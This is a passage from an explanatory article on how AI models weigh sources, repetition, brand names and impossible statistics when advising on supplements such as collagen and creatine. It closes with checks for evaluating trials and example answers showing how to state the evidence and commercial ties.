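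Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, or further training. They trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer prompts with a repeated table the way the original had answered them without the repetition. The training also rewarded the copy for keeping the original's answers when nothing was repeated.

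This method, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a table from a government source was set against one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked on kinds of source that weren't in the training data. But the researchers repeated the tables exactly, whereas marketing claims are often reworded. They also don't know whether the method would work in more realistic settings.

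### Why the two studies disagree

Source type strongly affected the models Schuster and colleagues tested, while source reliability had little effect on those in Learn2Discern. Differences in the models' prior information probably explain much of this. A model has no prior information about a fictional person's birthday, so the source label is one of the few things it can use. In Learn2Discern, the model had already given an answer, often a correct one, and could keep it regardless of what the site said.

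Schuster and colleagues also compared very different kinds of source, with names that made the kind obvious. Learn2Discern compared news sites with each other, so a model needed to know each site's reputation. Finally, Schuster and colleagues' main test forced the models to choose between two sources shown side by side, which draws attention to the contrast. When they added the option not to answer, most models still usually chose a side, and 11 of the 13 gave the same order of sources.

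If this explanation is right, source labels will affect an assistant's answers most on subjects it has little prior information about, such as the newly coined ingredient names described earlier.

### Do newer models recognise copied evidence?

In October, *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested more recent models on repetition. The researchers wrote 500 fictional disputes, such as one over where someone had stored a binder, and gave them to 13 models. Each dispute stated where every message came from, so they could repeat a message, add a second person passing on the same record, or replace the shared record with two separate ones.

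They also gave two disagreeing observers different track records, one right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, and then swapped the records. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices in the 300 most tightly controlled disputes. In the last three columns, a positive number means the models chose the answer in the messages more often.

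| Model | Swapping the track records | Repeating a message | Adding a person with the same record | Using a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

When asked directly, all five models identified the observer with the better track record at least 98% of the time. But when choosing an answer, Qwen3.8-27B made no use of this information and GPT-5.4 made almost none, while GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Some newer models therefore still show the gap that Ashkinaze and colleagues found in older ones between identifying the better source and using that information.

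The results on copying are more encouraging. GPT-5.4 gave almost no weight to a repeated message or a second messenger and a lot of weight to a separate record, which is close to ideal. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse, since repeating a message and then adding a messenger moved it by 27 points in total, as much as separate evidence did. GPT-6 Sol moved away from an answer when a message was repeated, which is also a mistake because a copy isn't evidence against a claim. It responded strongly to separate records here but hardly at all in another part of the study, so these figures don't show how a model treats independence in general.

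Zhang and colleagues then gave three Qwen models rules for weighing evidence, including one against counting reports of the same evidence as independent support. Adding the rules to an organised list of the facts increased the effect of a separate record by 19 to 22 points compared with the list alone. But the rules barely changed the effect of a second person passing on the same record, which stayed between 8 and 17 points, so the models still treated copies as additional support.

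Every dispute shown to these models stated who had copied whom, information that an assistant searching the web usually lacks. Twelve articles based on one press release about a collagen powder won't normally mention their shared source. The retrieval system would do better to trace that source first and attach it to each passage, so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

### Favoured shops and worse products

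Models also favour particular sources when they choose products. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, February 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by asking them to choose between pieces of content that had the same meaning but different source names. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly and consistently preferred certain sources.

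Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons involving electronics, but in 51% of those involving groceries. They were less consistent about popularity, with some favouring news accounts with more followers and others favouring accounts with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between stories.

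Their task with Amazon sellers is closer to buying a supplement. The models saw each seller's price, ratings, number of reviews and delivery time. GPT-4.1-Nano tended to choose highly rated sellers, and picked the cheapest one 48% of the time, or 70% when told to prioritise price. Popularity is a reasonable guide for judging delivery, because buyers who rate a seller can tell whether a parcel arrived late or damaged, but their ratings are much weaker evidence that the supplement works.

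In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues tested 12 models as agents searching the real web, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama-4-Maverick, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and moved them through every position in the search results, so that neither content nor position would favour one site. All 12 models preferred Walmart to the average source, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

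The researchers then paired items where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at cases where the agent chose exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). They chose it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

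"Worse" here means only that a language model, given the item's title and summary, rated it as meeting fewer of the user's stated requirements. A buyer might reasonably accept a missing feature to avoid a site with many counterfeits, which are a concern with supplements. Preferred sites might also have better items in ways the requirements didn't capture. To rule out such differences between items, Song and colleagues swapped only the site names. In shopping, agents chose the same item more often under the preferred name, by 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 65 for Llama-4-Maverick.

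Training may create such preferences. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. If each shop had the better product half the time, the models chose between them about equally. A model that often saw good products beside a famous name could similarly learn to use the name as a shortcut.

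General instructions to ignore the source did little in either study. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which barely changed their choices and sometimes strengthened the bias. Song and colleagues told five models that a site's address had no relation to the product's price, and the share choosing the preferred site changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption about a retailer with another.

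Supplying a missing fact is a better remedy. When a listing gave no price, some agents assumed a favourite retailer would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models, by 3 to 28 points. An assistant comparing two collagen powders should therefore look up a missing price, or tell the user it couldn't find one, instead of guessing from the shop's name.

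## Checking the claim when a source sounds scientific

Establishing whether a collagen powder firms the skin is much harder than looking up its price. An assistant can identify every speaker, discount the paid ones and count copied claims only once, and still get the answer wrong, because marketers also borrow the language of research.

NutraIngredients' *Collagen peptide supplement may fight wrinkles in healthy adults* (2025) reports a result that a brand can quote. Researchers from the South Korean food company Nongshim and the Korea Institute of Educational Facility Safety tested a branded ingredient in 70 adults and found improvements in several signs of skin ageing within eight weeks. The trial was randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled, meaning that chance decided who took collagen and who took a dummy product, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was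 which. These are real strengths, but they don't establish whether anyone could see the improvement in a mirror or whether a given tub contains the tested dose, and a brand can print "clinically tested" on the label either way.

### Eight checks in order

An assistant can usually do the early checks with only the label and a trial's summary. It can stop once a claim clearly fails one of them, but it should always look for harms, because the user may take the product anyway.

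1. What exactly is the claim? Better hydrated skin, firmer skin and fewer wrinkles are separate claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. "Supports skin health" is too vague for any trial to refute.
2. Did anyone test this ingredient at this dose? Grimes and Mahto (2026), in *Hydrolyzed Collagen for Skin Aging Meta‐Analyses Are Unreliable*, found that trials of collagen peptides (collagen broken into short fragments) used anything from about 0.25 g to 10 g a day. A product can therefore contain collagen but only a small fraction of the amount that worked in a trial. With no full US register of supplements, the assistant often has only the label to go on.
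3. What did the researchers compare it with? A before-and-after improvement could come from the weather or from expectation. A placebo group deals with both, provided that people can't tell which product they have. Collagen has a distinctive taste and texture, and according to Grimes and Mahto many trials gave few details of the placebo.
4. What did they measure? People's ratings of their own skin are easier to sway than an instrument's readings. In one trial of fish collagen, the self-rated improvements were larger than the measured ones, according to *Dietary Collagen Supplementation as a Strategy for Skin Health* (2026).
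5. How large was the difference? "Statistically significant" means only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that big. Grimes and Mahto point out that a 5% rise in measured hydration may be too small for the patient to notice.
6. Who paid for the trial, and who decided what to publish?
7. Has a separate group of researchers found the same thing? Two trials by one company are more informative than one, but they are not independent sources.
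8. What harm could it do at the dose people take? Parga and Coven link more than about 400 micrograms of selenium a day to sudden hair loss, more than 500 mg of niacin to flushing, and more than 40 mg of zinc to brittle hair and slow-healing wounds. Someone who takes several products can exceed a limit even if each is safe alone.

The sixth check needs more explanation because a sponsor can influence the published evidence without anyone falsifying data. It can leave disappointing trials unpublished or emphasise whichever outcome looked best. *Oral Collagen Peptides and Skin Rejuvenation* (Batool, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial that measured eleven kinds of outcome, from hydration to redness. A useless powder put through eleven unrelated tests, each with the usual 5% error rate, has about a 24% chance of at least one significant result in its favour. In drug and device research,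 a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies.

### Collagen and skin ageing

In 2025 Seung-Kwon Myung and Yunseo Park published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 23 randomised trials with 1,474 participants. Taken together, the trials showed a benefit from collagen for hydration, elasticity and wrinkles. But when Myung and Park split the trials by funding, only those funded by pharmaceutical or supplement companies showed a benefit. The higher-quality trials showed no significant effect on any of the three outcomes, and the lower-quality ones showed an effect only on elasticity.

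CosmeticsDesign's *Industry pushes back on meta-analysis concluding collagen supplements show no benefit* (2025) reports the collagen industry's objections. The Collagen Stewardship Alliance found wrong doses in the paper, including 50 g a day for a trial in which people took about 5.5 g. It also argued that Myung and Park had counted several trials with company ties as independent. Another group, Gelatin Manufacturers of the World, complained that Myung and Park hadn't used a recognised tool to judge quality. That is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's reply, which quotes the trials' scores on the Jadad scale, a standard tool. Douglas Jones of BioCell Technology said that companies usually hire outside firms to run their trials and have no influence on the data. But a company can still choose which trials to commission and which to publish.

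All three earn money from collagen, but an assistant can check a dose against the original paper no matter who reported the error. If they are right about the funding labels, Myung and Park's comparison is less reliable. That would do little to strengthen the case for collagen, because it would leave even fewer independent trials.

Grimes and Mahto counted the sponsors separately in two earlier meta-analyses that favoured collagen, one by de Miranda and colleagues (2021) and the other, *Effects of Oral Collagen for Skin Anti-Aging*, by Pu, Huang and colleagues (2023).

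| Meta-analysis and outcome | Company-funded trials that found a benefit | Other trials that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| de Miranda and colleagues, hydration | 4 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| de Miranda and colleagues, elasticity | 4 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Pu and colleagues, hydration | 6 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Pu and colleagues, elasticity | 5 of 12 | 1 of 5 |

Company-funded trials did better in every row, but there are very few independent trials. Even if independent trials of hydration succeeded as often as the company-funded ones in the third row, all three independent trials would fail about 16% of the time. The two meta-analyses also share many trials, so the four rows are not four separate pieces of evidence.

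Grimes and Mahto also found basic mistakes in both meta-analyses. Pu and colleagues entered one trial's effect on hydration as highly significant, although the researchers who ran the trial had reported no significant effect. Both teams sometimes confused the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from each other, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average. Reviews often express an effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard error is smaller, because it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With 36 people in each group, using the standard error by mistake makes the effect look six times as large, turning a small effect of 0.3 into a very large one of 1.8.

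An assistant can catch some errors without opening the original trials. *Effectiveness of dietary supplements for skin photoaging in healthy adults* (2025) reports a standardised mean difference of 4.38 for collagen's effect on skin elasticity in European trials. If elasticity follows a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 100,000 people on placebo would have skin as elastic as the average collagen taker's. The average height difference between men and women is about 2 on the same scale. The paper also gives a total of 306 participants for one group of trials, but its counts for Asia (291) and Europe (312) add up to 603.

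After correcting the data, Grimes and Mahto tested whether trials with higher doses found larger benefits. They found no significant relationship and concluded that the trials provide no evidence of benefit. This conclusion goes further than their test allows. If 2 g a day already gave the full benefit, 10 g would add nothing, and the test would find no relationship even if collagen worked. For hydration, the effect tended to rise with dose but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). A trial that compares two doses directly is better evidence, and *Dietary Collagen Supplementation as a Strategy for Skin Health* describes one in which 10 g a day reduced wrinkles more than 2.5 g.

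The meta-analysis by Batool and colleagues, published in July 2026, is more favourable. It covers 35 trials with 2,534 participants and reports a standardised mean difference of 0.44 for hydration. This means the average collagen taker has better hydrated skin than about 67% of people on placebo, compared with 50% if collagen did nothing. For elasticity, the average effect was 0.62 after the researchers removed two trials with strongly negative results, but zero with those trials included. They found no effect on wrinkles after removing one trial with an extreme result in collagen's favour. They answer the funding objection by citing only two independent trials. One of the 35 trials did not test collagen, and their own table describes its product as a "plant-based alternative".

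The size of an umbrella review, or review of reviews, can make its findings sound more decisive than they are, because it can inherit mistakes from the reviews it covers, and those reviews often include the same trials. Gotkine (2026), in *Collagen Supplements Beneficial for Dermal, Bone, Musculoskeletal Health*, reports on an umbrella review that covers 16 systematic reviews and 113 randomised trials and finds consistent benefits.

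On this evidence, an assistant can treat the claim that oral collagen improves skin hydration as possible but uncertain, and the claim that it reduces wrinkles as unsupported. In SciTechDaily's *Why dermatologists aren't recommending collagen supplements for aging skin*, Tufts dermatologist Farah Moustafa similarly says that dermatologists don't currently recommend oral collagen to treat skin ageing, though people may use it alongside better-supported options.

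### Creatine and strength

Fitness influencers promote creatine heavily, and many earn commission on it. Even so, the claim that creatine makes people stronger passes the checks far better than the claims about collagen. An assistant that looked only at who was speaking might distrust it anyway.

The well-supported claim is fairly narrow. People who lift weights and take about 3 to 5 g a day of creatine monohydrate, the form used in most trials, gain somewhat more strength than people who only train. In 2003 Eric Rawson and Jeff Volek reviewed 22 studies that compared lifters on creatine with lifters on a placebo. Strength rose by an average of 20% with creatine and 12% without it. The outcome, how much weight the buyer can lift, is easy to measure and is what she wants to improve. The mechanism is also well understood. Muscles use stored creatine to regenerate energy during short bursts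 of effort, and the supplement increases the store.

The EU's list of approved health claims lets sellers state that 3 g of creatine a day improves performance in repeated short bursts of intense exercise, and that it can enhance the effect of resistance training on strength in adults over 55. But in 2013 the European Food Safety Authority rejected a claim that VeriSol P, a branded collagen ingredient, improves skin elasticity, because the evidence didn't establish cause and effect. Gelatin manufacturers point out that regulators elsewhere, including in South Korea and Brazil, have accepted skin claims for collagen.

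An influencer may then claim that her brand's more expensive form of creatine works better than plain monohydrate. This is a new claim about a different ingredient, so the assistant has to start again from the first check. It should also mention that creatine can raise creatinine, which doctors measure to assess the kidneys, and that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor before taking it.

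### Retinoids and beef tallow

The FDA has approved creams containing tretinoin, a prescription retinoid, for acne and fine facial wrinkles, based on controlled trials. This evidence applies to tretinoin at the tested strengths. Retinol, the milder retinoid in many cosmetics, has fewer and smaller trials behind it, so a brand that cites tretinoin research to sell a retinol serum is using evidence for a different, stronger retinoid. The harms check also applies, because doctors advise against retinoids during pregnancy.

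Almatroud and colleagues found no clinical trials of beef tallow itself, only research with mixed results, mostly on its separate fatty acids. In one clinical study, linoleic acid shrank the tiny blocked pores that can develop into acne, but tallow contains little of it. Tallow contains much more oleic acid, which can make skin lose more water and might worsen eczema. Results for separate fatty acids can't show how the whole fat affects facial skin.

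Only 9 of the 200 tallow posts in the study cited any evidence, and none came from a dermatologist. Other physicians were the most likely to cite evidence, and most of their posts had commercial ties. Nine posts are too few for firm conclusions, but they suggest that an assistant shouldn't trust a post more just because it cites a study.

### Models that notice impossible statistics and use them anyway

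An assistant has to apply these checks while it combines several sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley tested whether models do this and reported more than a million runs with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

In each run, Pradhan and Goley had a model read an invented workplace chat in which sources disagreed about a number, and then give its own estimate. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The four sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst. Pradhan and Goley varied how scientific the analyst sounded. In some versions, the analyst gave only a figure, or a figure and a sound method, with or without statistics. In others, the method was sound but the statistics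 were impossible, or the method was jargon that didn't suit the question.

In one chat about customer retention, the analyst reports that 49% of customers stayed, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A margin of 0.03 points would require more than ten million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

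SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. If the others average 82, the analyst gives 49 and the model estimates 55, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82. The estimate is 82% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure. An index of 0 would mean that the analyst's figure had no effect on the estimate, and 1 that the estimate matched it.

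When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's retention claim and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Opus 4.5 also calculated roughly what the interval should have been. The models used this ability much less when they had to combine four sources. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For example, if adding valid statistics to a sound method raised the index from 0.40 to 0.60, adding impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55.

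Some models noticed the problem but carried on. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious, wrote that "something seems off", and still planned to estimate 52% to 55%. In the retention chats, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of runs, and even then they often endorsed the analyst.

The 74% average combines very different results. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 found the flaw when it saw only the claim, and how much of the four sources' total influence on its estimates came from the analyst. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

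| Scenario | Found the flaw in isolation | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Return on advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention chats, the analyst influenced Opus 4.5 no more with the impossible interval than with the method alone, which meets Pradhan and Goley's standard for a rational reader. In the advertising chats, Opus 4.5 rarely recognised the flaw even in isolation, so it usually had no knowledge to apply. The clearest failure was in the disease chats, where the flaw was a correlation of 0.97, higher than the underlying measurements allow. Opus 4.5 nearly always recognised this flaw in isolation, but the analyst influenced it more with the impossible correlation than with a realistic 0.71.

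Scientific jargon that didn't suit the question gave the analyst little extra influence. To find out why unsuitable methods and impossible numbers had such different effects, Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen and OLMo. Probes are simple classifiers used to detect a property from a model's internal activity. While the models combined sources, a probe trained in one scenario could distinguish sound methods from unsuitable ones in another, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar probe for valid and impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. The models' internal activity seems to reflect whether a passage reads like competent analysis, but not whether its numbers are possible.

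### Prompts and disclosures

Pradhan and Goley tried three additional instructions. The first told the models to think critically about all sources, and it changed little. The second told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third gave them a checklist of the specific kinds of flaw that appeared in the experiment, which nobody would know in advance. The table shows the Source Preference Index for three of the models when the analyst stood alone.

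| Model | Analyst's statistics | No instruction | Verify statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Impossible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Opus 4.5 | Valid | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Impossible | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Valid | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | Impossible | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Valid | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The researchers describe the result as blanket scepticism, because instructions that lowered trust in impossible statistics also lowered trust in valid ones. That description fits Sonnet 4.5, which lost about as much trust in both when told to verify them. It fits Opus 4.5 less well, because the same instruction lowered its index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. The checklist made GPT-5.4 similarly selective but made Qwen trust both kinds more. A developer would therefore have to test such an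 instruction on each model before relying on it.

The experiment also varied whether the analyst and two of the other sources disclosed a conflict of interest. According to the paper's appendices, the disclosures raised the index by only 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when the analyst stood alone, while adding a sound method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445. The disclosures only hinted at a conflict and didn't mention payment, which may explain why they raised trust at all. In some retention chats, the analyst mentioned having built the same model when first proposing the company as an investment. In some disease chats, the supposed conflict was that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier surge before anyone else, which sounds more like a qualification. The study therefore can't show how a model would react to a creator who says that the maker paid her.

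### From workplace chats to product advice

The 74% figure probably doesn't carry over to skincare or supplements. The models' training data contained nothing about the invented companies, but it includes a great deal about collagen. The models also had to estimate a number, while a user usually wants to know whether to buy something, and advertisements rarely contain confidence intervals.

The failure to use a check when combining sources is more likely to generalize, because other experiments have found similar failures. In those experiments, models identified the more reliable observer but then ignored the difference in reliability, and agents followed advice that they themselves rated as harmful.

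A developer could have the assistant check each study separately, before it sees the other sources, and attach the result to the passage. The assistant should do specific calculations, because a general request for criticism produces too much of it. When Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review valid claims, all six found fault with every claim. Ordinary software can do some of the arithmetic. If a brand claims that 93% of 20 women saw firmer skin, the figure must be wrong, because 18 of 20 is 90% and 19 of 20 is 95%.

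### When nobody has run a good trial

For many products, the search ends at the second check because nobody has tested the ingredient. That doesn't prove the ingredient is ineffective. The law doesn't require a trial before sale, and a company has little reason to pay for one on a cheap fat that any rival can also sell. If no trial exists, the assistant should leave its estimate roughly where the other evidence puts it, after discounting the sellers' enthusiasm because they profit from sales.

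Small trials that found no effect are also weak evidence against a product. Suppose a cream has a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with 35 people in each group would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Several large trials that found no effect would be much stronger evidence that the cream doesn't work.

The assistant can still use indirect evidence, such as studies of a product's ingredients or users' reports of stinging. It should also consider what the user would give up. Almatroud and colleagues describe how a dermatologist might answer a man with stable psoriasis who wants to try a homemade tallow balm. She advises him to keep using his prescribed treatment and, if he wants the balm as an extra moisturiser, to watch how his skin reacts. Someone who uses tallow on dry shins risks getting a rash and wasting money, but a 20-year-old who gives up an effective acne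 treatment for it may end up with scars.

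## Wording the answer so that the reader can judge the sources

The assistant has now judged that better hydration from collagen is possible but uncertain, that fewer wrinkles is unsupported, and that companies that sell collagen paid for most of the favourable trials. It has to fit this into a few sentences, and the important parts, including who funded the trials if that matters, have to be in the text because few people open the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*.

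### What to include, and in what order

For a question about whether to buy or use something, this order works well:

1. The direct answer, with the goal it applies to. "Probably not, if you want fewer wrinkles" is still accurate if the user stops reading there. "Yes", followed by four caveats, is not.
2. The strength of the evidence, in words that a reader could check, such as "three small trials" or "nobody has tested it".
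3. Who holds the view, if the user has to take somebody's word for it. An opinion about treatment needs a name. The fact that collagen is a protein doesn't.
4. Any interest that would change how far a reasonable person relied on that source.
5. What would change the advice, such as an allergy, a different goal or a tight budget.

A serious warning goes first. Someone who is pregnant and asks about retinoids needs to read "not during pregnancy" before anything about wrinkles.

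Many questions need only the first item. A user who asks which of two protein powders tastes less chalky wants to read "most buyers find the second one smoother", and a list of the reviewers' sponsors would distract from that answer. The assistant can leave out source details that wouldn't change what the user does.

People seem to want more detail as the stakes rise. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. Skincare questions cover most of that range, from matters of taste, such as a cream's scent, to medical questions, such as whether to use a cream instead of an acne prescription.

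### Three answers to the collagen question

Suppose a user asks, "Should I take collagen for my skin?" This is a poor answer:

> Yes! Collagen is a great addition to any skincare routine. Experts and users love it, and studies show that it improves hydration and elasticity and reduces the appearance of wrinkles. Many people notice firmer, more radiant skin after about eight weeks of daily use. For best results, you can take a high-quality, dermatologist-recommended powder from a trusted brand every day. Pairing it with vitamin C can support your body's collagen production.

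This one is too cautious:

> Everyone's skin is different, so I can't say whether collagen is right for you. Much of what you'll read about it comes from influencers, brands and affiliate sites with financial interests, and I'd treat all of it with caution. Some studies have reported benefits, but they have limitations and more research is needed. The FDA doesn't approve supplements before sale, and any supplement can carry risks. I'd suggest speaking to a dermatologist or another qualified professional before you start, and doing your own research.

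A better answer is about as long:

> Collagen probably isn't worth taking for wrinkles, because trials haven't reliably shown that it reduces them. It might hydrate skin slightly, but companies that sell collagen paid for most of the trials that found this. Farah Moustafa, a dermatologist at Tufts, says dermatologists don't currently recommend it for ageing skin. Daily sunscreen has better evidence. If dryness is your main concern and you don't mind spending money on something that might not work, you could try collagen, unless you're allergic to its source, often fish or beef.

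The better answer makes several changes to the poor one:

- "Experts and users love it" becomes one named expert and what she said. The users disappear, because they can't tell whether collagen reduced their wrinkles.
- "Studies show" becomes two statements, since the evidence on hydration is better than the evidence on wrinkles.
- The sentence about eight weeks goes, because it came from a company's brief.
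- "High-quality" and "trusted" go, because the reader can't check either.
- The advice on vitamin C goes too. It may be true, but it assumes the user has already decided to buy.
- Sunscreen comes in because the user presumably wants better skin more than she wants collagen. In a randomised trial of 903 Australian adults, published in 2013, Maria Celia Hughes and colleagues found less skin ageing after four and a half years in people told to apply sunscreen daily than in people who used it as they liked.

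The over-cautious answer is almost entirely accurate, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether to buy collagen. Its warning about financial interests would apply equally to creatine, which works, so it encourages blanket scepticism. The better answer links those interests to particular trials, so the reader can see which claim they weaken. It also replaces "any supplement can carry risks" with a specific risk, so that readers can tell whether it applies to them.

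The better answer doesn't mention influencers because it uses nothing from them. If it had used a sponsored video to describe the powder's taste, it would have needed to mention the sponsorship there.

The answer still has weaknesses. It relies on one dermatologist, Moustafa, to describe her whole profession, and a survey of dermatologists would be a better source. It also omits the collagen industry's complaint that researchers misclassified who funded some trials. The assistant should mention this complaint if the user asks about the funding.

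### Shorter answers for other users

Suppose a user trusts a creator called Maya (an invented name) and wants to buy a collagen powder with her discount code. The assistant might answer:

> Maya says in her video that she earns a commission on that code. She has used the powder, so she's a good guide to how it tastes and mixes. She can't tell from her own skin whether it prevents wrinkles, and trials haven't reliably shown that collagen does. If you still want to buy it, the code will lower your price.

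This answer keeps the user's trust in Maya where it is justified. It also corrects the one belief that might lead her to waste money, without suggesting that she was foolish to like Maya.

Another user asks which collagen powder is the most popular:

> Brand A is today's best-seller on Amazon's US site. Sales also depend on price and advertising, so they're weak evidence that it works.

The first sentence answers the question and names the measure, since "popular" could also mean searches or followers. The second is worth including because people treat popularity as a recommendation. In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) displayed the share of users who had supposedly found an AI answer helpful. The percentages were random, but high ones still raised trust in the answer and low ones reduced it.

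A third user wants a product name and nothing else:

> I'd choose unflavoured Brand B. An independent laboratory confirmed the dose on its label, and it costs the least per gram of the three that passed. I don't expect it to change wrinkles.

The user may already know what the last sentence says, but the assistant can't tell, and seven words take her very little time to read. If the only support for Brand B were a paid review, the assistant would have to mention that too, even to someone who asked for just a name.

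### Phrases that hide authority

Some common phrases give a claim authority without letting the reader see where it comes from.

| Phrase | What the reader can't tell | A version that states it (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| "Studies show" | How many, how large, who paid | "Two small trials, which the maker funded, found" |
| "Dermatologist recommended" | How many dermatologists, and whether they profit | "One dermatologist recommends it, and she owns the brand" |
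| "Clinically tested" | What the test found | "The maker tried it on 30 people for four weeks, without a placebo" |
| "Many users report" | Who they are, and whether anyone paid them | "About 40 of 500 shop reviews mention stinging" |
| "Experts agree" | Which experts, and on which point | "The American Academy of Dermatology recommends daily sunscreen" |

Phrases like "studies show" aren't always misleading. "Studies show that smoking causes lung cancer" leaves out nothing a reader needs, because the evidence is overwhelming and no detail about the studies would change her decision.

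Vague appeals to experts may make readers feel better equipped to judge an answer than they are. In a June 2025 experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or the dose of a drug. Some screenshots combined source icons with a sentence about confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant". In some cases that sentence appeared above advice to water the plant every day, which is bad for it. Participants rated how well the chatbot helped them evaluate the answer. This design scored highest, averaging 3.50 out of 5, although the sentence named no expert. The differences were small, and the designs that scored just below it weren't reliably worse, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

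### Describing a commercial tie without implying dishonesty

An accurate description of a source's tie to a product includes what the tie is, how the assistant knows about it, and which claim it affects. For example, the assistant could write, "She owns the company that makes this serum, according to its website." The reader can then decide how much to trust her claims about the serum, whereas "She's biased" gives only the assistant's verdict, which may be unfair.

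Small words can imply guilt. If an answer says that a creator "admits" a brand sponsored her video, it sounds as if somebody caught her. With "says", it sounds as if she is obeying the law. "She's a dermatologist, but she sells this serum" suggests that the second fact cancels the first. Changing "but" to "and" lets the reader weigh both.

The assistant should also describe the creator's tie to the brand correctly, distinguishing a free jar from a fee and a deal that ended in 2023 from a current one. If it found no disclosure, it can accurately say "I couldn't find out whether the brand paid her", but should include this only if the answer relies on that creator.

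When an assistant compares a creator who discloses a commission with one who discloses nothing, mentioning only the commission makes the more open creator look worse. The assistant can write that the first creator earns a commission, which she discloses, and that it is unknown whether the second earns one.

The same applies to research. An assistant can explain why the funding matters, without accusing anyone of inventing data, by saying "The maker paid for this trial, so I'd want another group to repeat it."

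### How readers respond to length and hedging

Longer answers seem to make people more confident without making them better judges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers scored how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

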